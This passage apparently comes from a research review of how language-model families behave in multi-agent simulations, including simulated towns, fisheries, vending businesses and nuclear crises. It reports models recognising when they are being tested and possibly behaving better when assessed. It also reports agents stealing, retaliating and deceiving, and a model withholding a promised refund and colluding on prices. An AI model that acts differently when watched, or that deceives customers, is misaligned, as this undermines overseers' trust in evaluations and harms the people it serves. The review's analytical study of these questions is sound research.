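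Memory doesn't explain every failure. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40, which fits neither the human result nor the incentive. In the ordinary game alone, it would have seemed to be maximising its points. The models were also asked whether they recognised the games, but their answers predicted none of their behaviour.

Larger models may follow altered payoffs better than the small models in SILICA. Agents in Emergence World have no textbook result to repeat, but stories about lawless towns are common, and an agent could be continuing one. Researchers could test this by making theft pointless, for instance by having the harness return stolen credits immediately and telling every agent in advance that it will. If Grok's agents still stole, they could not be doing it because they needed credits.

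### Agreement that came from a list

Bin Tareaf's first explanation of the naming game turned out to be wrong. In six models, the 24 agents agreed on a name within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which SILICA can detect agreement. In the five of these models with a surviving full record, the agents matched from the first interaction, always on the first name in the list. Bin Tareaf concluded that they were recalling a convention rather than negotiating one.

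But every agent had seen the ten names in the same order, and the software replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with a random name. Seven of the eight models still reached agreement in every run, but they took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. The five models with full records still converged on the same name wherever it stood in the list, so their agents shared a preference for the name itself. The agents also negotiated to some extent, which the common order had hidden.

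Copies of one model can therefore agree without persuading one another. This may partly explain the 98% approval rate in the Claude town, where ten agents with the same weights read the same proposals. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini town also had ten copies of one model, and its approval rate was within the range that Akkil and colleagues consider healthy.

### Can models tell when they are in a test?

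In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models distinguish tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each record, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

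Accuracy here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real exchange, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect accuracy would give 1. Accuracy ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a trial with 250 records, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the Claude town, reached about 0.91 and GPT-5.1 about 0.82. Model families therefore differ in their ability to tell tests from real exchanges, which could affect how they behave in any experiment.

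All the models tended to judge exchanges written by Claude as more like real use, and which model wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variance in scores for real exchanges. Mixing records from different models could therefore change which model seemed best at spotting tests, so Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for this confound.

Being able to answer "is this a test?" is different from raising the question unprompted. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that the same model often identified the precise purpose of an alignment test when it read the transcript. According to Anthropic, spoken awareness of being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

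Models that don't reason mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still detect them. Grok ran without reasoning in its own town, so if its agents never mentioned a test, that would be weak evidence that the model hadn't recognised one.

There is also evidence that recognising a test changes how models behave. Li and colleagues report that several teams found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to test awareness. When the teams strengthened or suppressed these patterns, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models mentioning tests and behaving well, because the researchers intervened on the signal directly. However, the intervention may have altered other things in the model. It also requires access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model could not repeat it.

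### "This is a game" and "I am being assessed"

An agent may behave unusually well if it suspects it is being assessed, or worse than it otherwise would if it thinks it is in a game where nobody can get hurt. Li and colleagues mention both possibilities, but measures of test awareness often combine them. For example, the scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a "simulated environment" or "sandbox" as signs that a model thinks it is being evaluated.

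Grouping agents that suspect an assessment with agents that think they are in a game can hide large effects. Suppose agents steal on 10% of occasions when they suspect nothing, 2% when they suspect an assessment and 18% when they think they are in a game. If the "aware" agents are split evenly between the two groups, they will steal on 10% of occasions on average, and awareness will seem to make no difference.

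Emergence World's prompt looks more like a game than an exam. It introduces the agent as a resident of "an agent civilization", scores its needs from 0 to 100 and mentions many secrets to uncover. The characters have names with version numbers, such as Flora v1.01. The published template doesn't mention anyone judging the agent's conduct. But a model could still infer that researchers were watching, and in the second season some agents thought that humans might end the experiment.

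Claude's agents may have stayed peaceful because they suspected they were being tested, and Grok's may have fought because they thought the punches weren't real. Neither explanation has direct support. The 18 confirmed deceptions in the Claude town count somewhat against the first explanation, since an agent trying to impress an examiner would presumably avoid lying as well as punching, unless it expected the examiner to look only for violence.

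Researchers could first count the remarks of each kind in the logs. They could then run four versions of the prompt, with and without a sentence saying that the town is a simulation, and with and without one saying that researchers will assess the agents' conduct. If Claude's agents remained peaceful and Grok's violent in all four, neither belief would explain the difference well.

### An agent that knows its model's name

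Every agent's prompt in Emergence World includes the line "Your brain is powered by {llm_model}", and the harness fills in the model's name. Many people think of Claude as careful and Grok as provocative, and Gizmodo's joke about Elon Musk's chatbot relied on that stereotype. A model trained on such descriptions might act them out when the prompt says which model it is, much as it would act out any other role.

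Akkil and colleagues did not test this. None of their five conditions hid a name or swapped it for another. If *Y*(*w*, *n*) is the average number of crimes in a town whose agents have weights *w* and read the name *n*, the difference between the Grok and Claude towns is

*Y*(Grok, "Grok") − *Y*(Claude, "Claude") = [*Y*(Grok, "Grok") − *Y*(Grok, "Claude")] + [*Y*(Grok, "Claude") − *Y*(Claude, "Claude")]

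The published comparison of the Grok and Claude towns gives only the sum of two effects. The first is the change in behaviour when agents running on Grok's weights see the name "Grok" instead of "Claude". The second is the change in behaviour from using Grok's weights instead of Claude's when the agents in both towns see the name "Claude". Separating the two effects requires running Grok's weights under Claude's name.

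Some studies have varied names in simpler settings. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), pairs of models played a public goods game for 20 rounds, and each model had 10 points per round to contribute or keep. The prompt described the opponent either as another AI agent or, falsely, as the model itself. For example, one prompt told GPT-4o that it was playing GPT-4o.

The name changed average contributions by up to about four points, but the direction depended on the instructions. When both players were told to maximise their own payoff, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.3 points more to a supposed copy of itself and GPT-4o gave 3.0 more. When both players were told to put collective welfare first, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0.4 points less and GPT-4o gave 2.3 less.

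These effects changed with the experimental setup. In a second experiment, Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The increases between the selfish players shrank to 0.5 and 0.1 points. In a third, four real copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played together. Under collective instructions, they gave more when told they were playing copies of themselves, whereas the supposed copies had given less. The name clearly had an effect, but no simple rule such as "models favour themselves" would have predicted it.

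Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, came closer to a full swap. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of openly available models into groups that had to elect a leader or agree on members to exclude. Some groups saw no model names, some saw the true names and some saw shuffled names, so an agent running on Qwen might read that it was a Gemma. They ran each configuration 50 times.

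From records of who contacted and agreed with whom, the researchers identified clusters of agents and compared them with the model families. A score near 0 means that the clusters were unrelated to the families, and 1 means that they coincided. These are the ranges for groups with equal numbers from each family:

| Names the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Electing a leader | Excluding members |
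|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.03–0.08 | 0.04–0.05 |
| True | True families | 0.28–0.53 | 0.61–0.76 |
| Shuffled | Names shown | 0.23–0.35 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Shuffled | True families | 0.04–0.10 | 0.03–0.13 |

The agents sided with those who had the same label, whichever model was behind it. Showing true names also lowered the groups' average success rate from 96% to 81%. A researcher who had run only groups with true names might have concluded that models naturally get on better with agents running the same model.

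When Del Giudice and colleagues replaced the model names with colours such as teal and coral, the groups split along the colours, so this effect does not require reputation. The experiment measured alliances, not aggression, so it doesn't show whether an agent becomes more violent on reading that it is Grok. Emergence World's template lists neighbours by name, location and rough wealth but not by model, so agents in the mixed town could form such factions only if they learned one another's models in some other way.

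Writing style is one such way. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a test in which models must identify the family behind a reply from its tone and phrasing alone. Del Giudice and colleagues found that models rated messages from their own family as slightly more predictable, but without labels this similarity did not produce factions.

An agent's own name is easy to change. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changed it with an opening line such as "You are Gemini Flash, a large language model trained by Google." No one was known to have tried this in a long-running simulated town as of early October 2026.

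Giving agents a false model name would need a control, because fine-tuning often teaches a model its own name. An agent that runs on Claude but is told it is Grok might ignore that line or treat the mismatch as a sign of a test. Researchers could therefore add one town where agents are given an invented model name and another where they are given none. If Grok's agents fought in every town, their model's reputation would be an unlikely cause, although a model that had learned its name in training might still have that information without the prompt.

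## How do past events and other agents change what a model does?

By Day 10 in Emergence World, an agent's prompt can include numbered memories, summaries of earlier events and conversations, and a list of neighbours sorted into close bonds, friendships, complications and tensions. Most of that text comes from what the agent and its neighbours have done, so two agents that started with almost the same prompt may have very different ones by the second week.

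### An agent reads its own history

Akkil and colleagues built a harness that records events automatically. Agents also write their own memories, keep diaries that they can reread, and label other agents as rivals or best friends. They can write convictions in a part of the prompt called the soul, which is described in the template as overriding all other context. Suppose a neighbour robs an agent on Day 2 and the agent writes in its soul that nobody can be trusted. That sentence stays in its prompt on every later turn unless the agent removes it. A researcher who first looked at the agent on Day 12 could easily mistake its distrust for a trait of the model.

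*Agent Drift* (2026) describes this as a feedback loop, in which one needlessly long reply sets a precedent for more long replies. Summaries can also distort past events, because a harness that repeatedly shortens its own summaries loses detail each time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls the result semantic drift. For example, "Flora took five credits after I refused to pay the tax" might become "Flora stole from me" and then "Flora is an enemy". The last version omits the tax and could lead the model to take revenge.

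Stored text can change what agents do as well as what they write. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of preferences such as impatience or thrift, then set them tasks where those preferences should not have mattered. The memories made the models choose worse settings for their tool calls, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Inside the models, the biased memories had effects similar to those of explicit instructions.

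Dabas and colleagues refined their 105 scenarios over several rounds as a stress test, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. They also supplied the memories, whereas agents in a town accumulate their own. But the wide range of rates suggests that memories sway some models more easily than others. If so, two models with the same history could still come to behave differently.

The length of the history can matter too, as it did for Llama 4 Scout, which went from almost always cooperating to never cooperating when its prompt covered five past rounds instead of three. But a longer history doesn't have to mean ever more drift. *Drift No More?* (2025) tracked how far models strayed from a reference over many turns, in rewriting tasks and in simulated conversations with customers, and proposes that drift can settle at a stable level. In a simple version of this idea, the drift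 *d* after each turn is

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *a* × *d*ₜ + *b*

where *a* is the fraction of the existing drift that carries over and *b* is the new drift. If *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 2, drift rises from 0 to 2, 3.6 and 4.9, and levels off at *b*/(1 − *a*) = 10. If *a* is 1, it grows by 2 on every turn without limit. The Gemini town's crimes rose almost in a straight line, which means that the daily rate was roughly constant. That looks more like behaviour that had settled than behaviour that kept getting worse, although agents that had never drifted at all would produce the same line.

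When a model's own agents create a town's history, that history is part of the result, not a confound. The feuds in the town that Akkil and colleagues ran on Grok are an example. But the feuds make it hard to tell what Grok would have done on Day 4 with a calmer past. To find out how much the history mattered, researchers could copy the town after two days, including the agents' memories, and continue one copy on Grok and another on Claude. If Claude's agents carried on the feuds, the history would be enough to sustain them.

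### When the neighbours change too

In statistics, interference means that one subject's outcome depends on the treatment others receive. In a vaccine trial, vaccinating one child may protect an unvaccinated brother. In a simulated town, the treatment is the model an agent runs on, and the agent's behaviour can also depend on which models its neighbours run on.

Let *Y*ᵢ(*m*, *n*) be the average number of crimes that agent *i* commits when it runs on model *m* and its nine neighbours run on the models in the list *n*. With four models and ten agents, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to assign the models. The four single-model towns cover four of them. A comparison of the Grok and Claude towns estimates

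*Y*ᵢ(Grok, nine Groks) − *Y*ᵢ(Claude, nine Claudes)

which changes the agent's own model and all its neighbours' models at once. The ten agents in the Grok town are therefore not ten independent tests of Grok. Each one shows how Grok behaves among nine other Groks, and no number of reruns can separate the effect of the agent's model from the effect of its neighbours.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports contributions from groups in which every agent ran on the same model. Claude's agents contributed an average of 10.0 of their 20 tokens, Gemini's 12.0 and Grok's 1.5. The study calls these baseline dispositions, but such averages could also arise if the models differed only in their first move and then all matched their group's average contribution from the previous round. A group that opened at 10 tokens would stay at 10, and a group that opened at 1.5 would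 stay at 1.5. If one agent from the low-contributing group joined nine from the other, it would give about nine tokens in the second round. There is no evidence that these models follow such a rule, but averages from single-model groups can't rule it out.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies a similar problem in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When every player runs on the same model, an agent that responds to the stakes can look the same as one that follows a fixed rule. The study therefore also uses partners whose behaviour is fixed, so that the best response is known. Most models contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk, which suggests they were acting more from habit than from calculation.

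The mix of agents can affect outcomes even when the models stay the same. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) used prompts to make agents altruistic or selfish, with ten trials per condition. Altruistic populations did best in a harsh environment, but mixed populations did better in a rich one. In their post, Akkil and colleagues suggest that mixing models may partly restrain runaway conflict. If towns work similarly, the benefits of mixing could depend on how scarce credits are.

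### Who committed the crimes in the mixed town?

Akkil and colleagues give these figures for the mixed town's ten agents:

| Agent | Role | Model | Violations | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 102 | 3.1% |
| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 3 | 0.6% |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 9 | 1.4% |
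| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 1 | 0.2% |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0.0% |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 4 | 2.0% |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0.1% |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 3 | 0.07% |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0.0% |

Grok's rate fell the most compared with the single-model towns, from 4.6% to 0.4%. Gemini's fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.4% to 0.5%, and Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", in which agents take on the norms of the population around them. They conclude that safety is a property of the whole system as well as the model.

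### Did calmer neighbours restrain Grok?

Grok's agents may have behaved better in the mixed town because most of their neighbours were peaceful, but they also filled only three of the ten roles there. Grok's 0.4% in the mixed town covers Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, while its 4.6% in the Grok town covers all ten characters. Flora and Anchor, who fought over credits on the Grok town's first evening, ran on Gemini in the mixed town. The population and the roles changed together, and either could have lowered Grok's average.

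To test whether roles could explain the whole fall, suppose that Genome, Anvil and Blackbox behaved no differently in the Grok town, and that all ten agents there were equally active. The other seven would have needed an average rate of (10 × 4.6 − 3 × 0.4)/7, or 6.4%, to bring the town's average to 4.6%. That is possible, since Flora reached 7.8% on Gemini. But Kade's rate in the Grok town was only 3.6%, so the remaining six would have had to average 6.9%. Blackbox also threw the first punch in the Grok town, so it is less likely to have been equally calm in both towns. Roles could explain the whole fall, but they seem more likely to explain only part of it. Publishing the rates for Genome, Anvil and Blackbox from the Grok town's log would largely settle the matter.

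The size of the fall in Grok's violation rate is also uncertain, because it is unclear how the 4.6% was calculated. In the mixed town, Grok's agents committed ten violations in 2,277 actions. If the 4.6% is the Grok town's 183 crimes divided by its total actions, that town had only about 4,000 actions. The same calculation gives about 13,000 actions for the Gemini town, 500 for the GPT-5-mini town and 17,000 for the mixed town. That would leave about 36,000 of the study's 70,489 actions for the Claude town, or 3,600 per agent, but Kade took only 1,826 there.

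The totals fit Kade's figure better if the rates for the single-model towns come from a broader count of violations. If that count also included threats, the comparison may still be fair, because one of Kade's three violations in the mixed town was a threat. But if Akkil and colleagues used the classifier's count, which was 414 for the Grok town and included failed attempts, the town's agents took about 9,000 actions. The town's 183 crimes would then be 2% of those actions, and Grok's rate would have fallen about fivefold rather than tenfold. These are estimates from rounded figures, and Kade may have been less active than its neighbours.

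The idea of normative drift also needs a clearer account of which norm the agents adopted. Akkil and colleagues describe the population around Grok's agents as a "low-violation majority" when they explain Grok's fall, but they describe the same town as having a "high-violation majority" when they praise Claude's two agents for their research. The first description is right by number of agents, since eight of the ten committed only 21 of the 237 violations. The seven neighbours of Grok's agents had an average violation rate of about 2% but a median of 0.6%. Grok's agents ended up at 0.4%, which is about right if they copied a typical neighbour but too low if they moved towards the average, since that would have left them between 2% and 4.6%.

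Neighbours can also reduce crime without changing anyone's norms. Much of the violence in the Grok town was retaliation. An agent that punches only when another agent punches it will commit fewer crimes in a calmer town, even though its disposition is the same. To distinguish this from a change of norms, Akkil and colleagues could count how often Grok's agents were attacked in each town and what share of those attacks they returned. If the share is the same in both towns, the neighbours changed only how often Grok's agents were provoked.

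### Kade and the arsonist

In their post, Akkil and colleagues suggest that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, because Claude's agents were peaceful in their own town but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed one. One agent, Kade, committed all of those violations. On Day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole its credits twice.

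Kade ran on Claude in both towns, so this comparison holds the role constant, unlike the one for Grok. Chance alone could explain the difference in Kade's record. At its violation rate in the mixed town, Kade would have had a 26% chance of committing no violations in its 1,826 actions in the Claude town. But the other nine agents in the Claude town committed no crimes either, so the circumstances probably mattered.

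The clearest difference in circumstances is that nobody in the Claude town burned down Kade's home. Kade may have been disposed to retaliate in both towns but had a reason to in only one. It stole only twice in the whole run, both times from Flora. If it had learned that theft was normal, we might expect it to rob other neighbours or keep stealing. Lovely, the other Claude agent, lived in the same town and committed no violations. It spent part of its time building a brick monument to dead agents, and published a statistical analysis of the town's aggression.

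Kade's record supports the claim that a test in a peaceful town can miss behaviour that appears in a violent one. It gives little support to the stronger claim that Claude's agents absorbed their neighbours' norms. Akkil and colleagues describe the violations as retaliatory but present them as an example of normative drift.

### Giving every persona to every model

A second mixed town with the roles assigned differently would have helped to separate Gemini's effects from those of Flora's role. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) did this on a much larger scale, though in a simpler society. The study ran 214 simulated social networks, each with 20 to 40 agents and two, three or four models. Each agent had a persona based on a real account on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, including the account's name, biography and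 some of its earlier posts. The prompt never named the model.

Each run had 100 steps. In each step, about 30% of the agents became active, saw a feed of posts and could write a post or a comment. Roytburg and Ippolito rotated the models between runs, so that a persona's model changed from one run to the next.

An invented example shows why swapping personas between models helps. Suppose that one group of personas attracts 12 comments per post on its own and another attracts 8, and that model A adds 2 to either group while model B adds nothing. If A gets the popular personas, it leads by 14 to 8. If the models then swap personas, A trails by 10 to 12. The gaps are +6 and −2, and they average to 2, the true effect of using A instead of B. A single run, like Emergence World's mixed town, provides only one of these gaps.

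OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was consistently popular. In runs with two or three models, its agents received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments, and they were the most-commented group in 94% of the runs that included them. Mistral's Magistral-Small was consistently unpopular. When Roytburg and Ippolito held every other assignment in the network fixed, the same persona averaged 11.5 comments per post on gpt-oss and 8.9 on Magistral.

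They also calculated how much of the variance in comments per post each factor could explain on its own:

| Factor | Two models | Three models | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 8.6% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Agent's own model | 10.2% | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Agent's own model and the others in the network | 27.8% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

The third row measures interference. In two-model networks, an agent's own model explains 10.2% of the variance, and adding the identity of the other model raises this to 27.8%. An agent's popularity therefore depended heavily on which other model's agents were there to read and comment. In the four-model networks, the same four models were always present, so their identities added no information.

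The model's share could have tripled for reasons other than the number of models. The four-model networks always included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular models, while only one in ten of the possible pairs did. That wider spread of models would raise the model's share by itself, just as a wider range of prompts raises the prompt's share. The four-model networks also used only two random selections of personas. They left out Google's Gemma too, but that doesn't explain the increase, because without Gemma the model's share still rises from 8.1% with two models to 18.9% with three and 31.7% with four.

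The model's effect also held up better than the persona's on data not used to fit the calculation. In the four-model networks, predictions based on the model explained 32% of the variance in that data, while predictions based on the persona were worse than guessing the average. With 43 personas and few runs of each, part of the persona's original 5.6% was probably chance.

A model's popularity could depend on which other models were in the network. Roytburg and Ippolito also report 39 further four-model networks that included Gemma. Gemma came last in 30 of them, although its posts had attracted more comments than average in the two-model networks. Magistral came last in 23 of the 24 networks without Gemma but usually avoided last place in those with Gemma. So even with rotation, a model's rank describes its performance against particular competitors.

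The platform's rules also mattered. To stop any model from flooding the feed, the software temporarily blocked models that had posted more than their share. In a test without this limit, GLM-4, a Chinese model, wrote at least 74% of the posts. In one three-model network, gpt-oss went from receiving 27% more comments than random mixing would produce to receiving 52% fewer. The limit makes sense for measuring the appeal of individual posts, but results obtained with it don't show which model would dominate a platform without it.

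The long-run feedback described earlier doesn't seem to explain gpt-oss's popularity, because its lead was present in the first quarter of the comments and had shrunk by the last. The lead seems to come from what gpt-oss writes, since knowing which model wrote a post added almost nothing to predictions that accounted for the post's length and style. Reasoning may have contributed to that style. Roytburg and Ippolito used the same temperature for every model but turned off reasoning for Qwen and not for gpt-oss, so their results compare configurations, not just weights.

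Rotation makes this much stronger evidence of a model effect than the mixed town provides, but the effect is on how many comments a post receives. The agents could not steal credits, burn homes or lose energy. The five models were also small, openly available ones with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and none of them ran a town in Emergence World. Although OpenAI made both gpt-oss and GPT-5-mini, the popularity of gpt-oss is weak evidence of how GPT-5-mini would treat a neighbour.

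## Do the same differences appear in other simulations?

Emergence World gave Claude's agents a reputation for keeping order, Grok's for fighting, Gemini's for being inventive and lawless, and GPT's for doing too little to stay alive. If these are traits of the model families, they should also appear under other rules, prompts and harnesses. Other researchers have compared models in survival games, shared fisheries, simulated shops and nuclear crises.

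### Three Qwens in one society

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, put five small, openly available models into one society, one agent per model, where every token costs energy. Each day the agents recommend actions to one another, and then each attempts a job, donates energy or does nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 energy, depending on difficulty, and a wrong answer earns nothing. An agent that generates *T* tokens on a model of size *S* (roughly its parameters in billions) pays

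0.015 × *T* × √*S*

and shuts down when its energy runs out, unless another agent donates some. Hansen and colleagues ran each condition five times for up to 30 days. They told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's. The table gives days active in the main experiment, with standard deviations, and the share of job attempts that went to hard jobs across all experiments.

| Model | Days active, own energy | Days active, group energy | Hard jobs, own energy | Hard jobs, group energy |
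|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 23.8 ± 8.8 | 58% | 62% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 28% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 ± 0.0 | 28.8 ± 2.7 | 22% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 ± 9.5 | 19.2 ± 2.6 | 57% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 ± 1.6 | 10.4 ± 1.7 | 16% | 9% |

Three of the five models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen3.5-4B survived, but Qwen3.5-9B died within a week, so testing only one of them would have been misleading about the family as a whole.

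Part of that gap comes from the rules, which deduct 1.5 times as much energy per token from the 9B model as from the 4B model (√9/√4). The 9B model also generates more tokens. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the size term from the formula, it still used 2.2 times as much energy per day as the 4B model, and 1.5 × 2.2 roughly accounts for the 3.2-fold difference in the main experiment. Without the size term, all five agents survived every run. But dropping the term also cut the energy deducted per token by at least half for every model, so the larger models may have survived because each token used less energy, not because the rate was the same for all models.

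Job choice looks more like a disposition, because the five models rank in the same order for hard jobs under both objectives. Both Qwen3.5 models are at the bottom under the selfish objective, while Qwen3-8B is close to the top. Survival varied with model size, and risk-taking may have varied with model version, though two models are little evidence. Donations depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, no model donated when told to maximise its own energy, but donations made up 29% of Gemma's actions when the goal was to maximise the group's energy.

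### Who can share a lake?

The best-known comparison of this kind is now history. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave doubles each month, up to the same limit, so they can take 50 tons between them for ever. If the stock falls below five tons, the fish die out. The agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. Piatti and colleagues also retold the problem as a shared pasture and a polluted river, and ran each version five times per model. These are the Claude and GPT results over all 15 runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the mean:

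| Model | Runs that lasted all 12 months | Mean months survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 1.0 ± 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0 of 15 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 15 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 ± 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 ± 2.2 |

The best Claude and the best GPT are one run apart. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus are seven runs apart.

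Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to models that could not work out the long-term effects of their catch, although emptying the lake in the first month looks greedy. A model's skill at forming beliefs about the other agents correlated strongly with survival (0.83). GovSim therefore measures capability as well as willingness to share. For this reason, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a successor that adds rulers with special powers, plots survival against separate tests of reasoning, with five simulations per model and condition.

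Scores from GovSim's successors can't be compared directly with the original scores. *Theory of Scene* (2026) keeps GovSim's arithmetic but removes the monthly conversation and a hint about what would happen if everyone took the same amount. Piatti and colleagues had found that conversation reduced overuse by 21%, so a newer model that scores lower without conversation might still manage the fishery better than an older model that scored higher with it.

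### Newer models in cooperation games

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison of newer models. Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, then turn each strategy into code. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy that served the group and half for one that served the player. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each game. Willis and colleagues tested every strategy against all possible sequences of moves by three opponents over seven rounds and recorded how often the strategy cooperated. The standard errors are two points or less.

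| Game | Attitude | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Group | 68% | 39% | 67% |
| Collective risk | Group | 79% | 70% | 91% |
| Common pool | Group | 51% | 33% | 67% |
| Public goods | Self | 8% | 14% | 9% |
| Collective risk | Self | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| Common pool | Self | 28% | 12% | 15% |

Gemini's group-minded strategies cooperate least in all three games, but its selfish strategies cooperate most in the public goods game, so the pattern depends on the instruction. Cooperation levels also don't translate directly into group welfare. In public goods games, Gemini's strategies kept welfare highest when many players were selfish. In the common-pool game, which resembles GovSim, they did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every player was group-minded. Claude's and GPT's group-minded strategies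 did well at every size up to 256. Claude 3 Haiku emptied GovSim's lake in the first month of every run in 2024, so small models have probably improved, although writing a strategy on request is easier than negotiating one.

None of these comparisons includes Grok, but *Cooperation Without Adaptation* does, using the game where a group must contribute enough to a pool to avoid a shared loss. Six copies of one model start with 40 units each and must contribute 120 in total, or 20 per player. The study covers five models in 3,950 games, with ten games per condition. At low and high risk, Grok 4.20 contributed 35.1 units on average, compared with 20.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 19.9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 18.4 for Qwen3-235B.

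Grok was the most generous model family in this study, which is very different from how it behaved in the five towns. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, it was the least generous, with its agents giving 1.5 of their 20 tokens while Claude's and Gemini's gave 10 or more.

Grok's groups always reached the target, but they kept contributing long after the pool was full. Across all risk levels, they ended with an expected 5.0 units per player, compared with 20.0 for Gemini's groups. The prompt doesn't show the running total, so some of the excess may come from arithmetic errors. One rewording of the prompt, with the same rules, cut Grok's average contribution to 20.6 units, almost exactly a fair share, but barely changed the other four models' contributions.

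### A shop that kept the refunds

Andon Labs tests models by having them run a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (2025) presents the original version as a measure of long-term coherence, which is a capability. The tasks are simple, but it is hard to keep doing them properly over months of simulated time. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, lasts a simulated year, and scores each model by its final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

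From a starting balance of $500, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of $8,017, Gemini 3 Pro with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. These averages don't show whether the models' individual runs overlapped. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a later test in which three models ran competing machines in one market. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Balances from the two tests aren't comparable, because the rivals in the second affected one another's sales. A Claude model led both tests, but an earlier one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had lost to Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark used in the first.

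Claude's conduct in the shop is harder to reconcile with the town without crimes. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". When several models competed, it also agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Emergence World did not test this kind of commercial honesty, and the town ran on a different Claude model, Sonnet 4.6. Claude was also not the only model to behave this way, since GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the later competition and soon sold below it.

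### Deadlines and nuclear weapons

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models lead rival nations in a simulation. Their main finding was a similarity between the models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first and that most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each met each rival six times, in different scenarios, and played one game against a copy of themselves, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender up to all-out nuclear war. These are the results against rivals:

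| Model | No deadline | Deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

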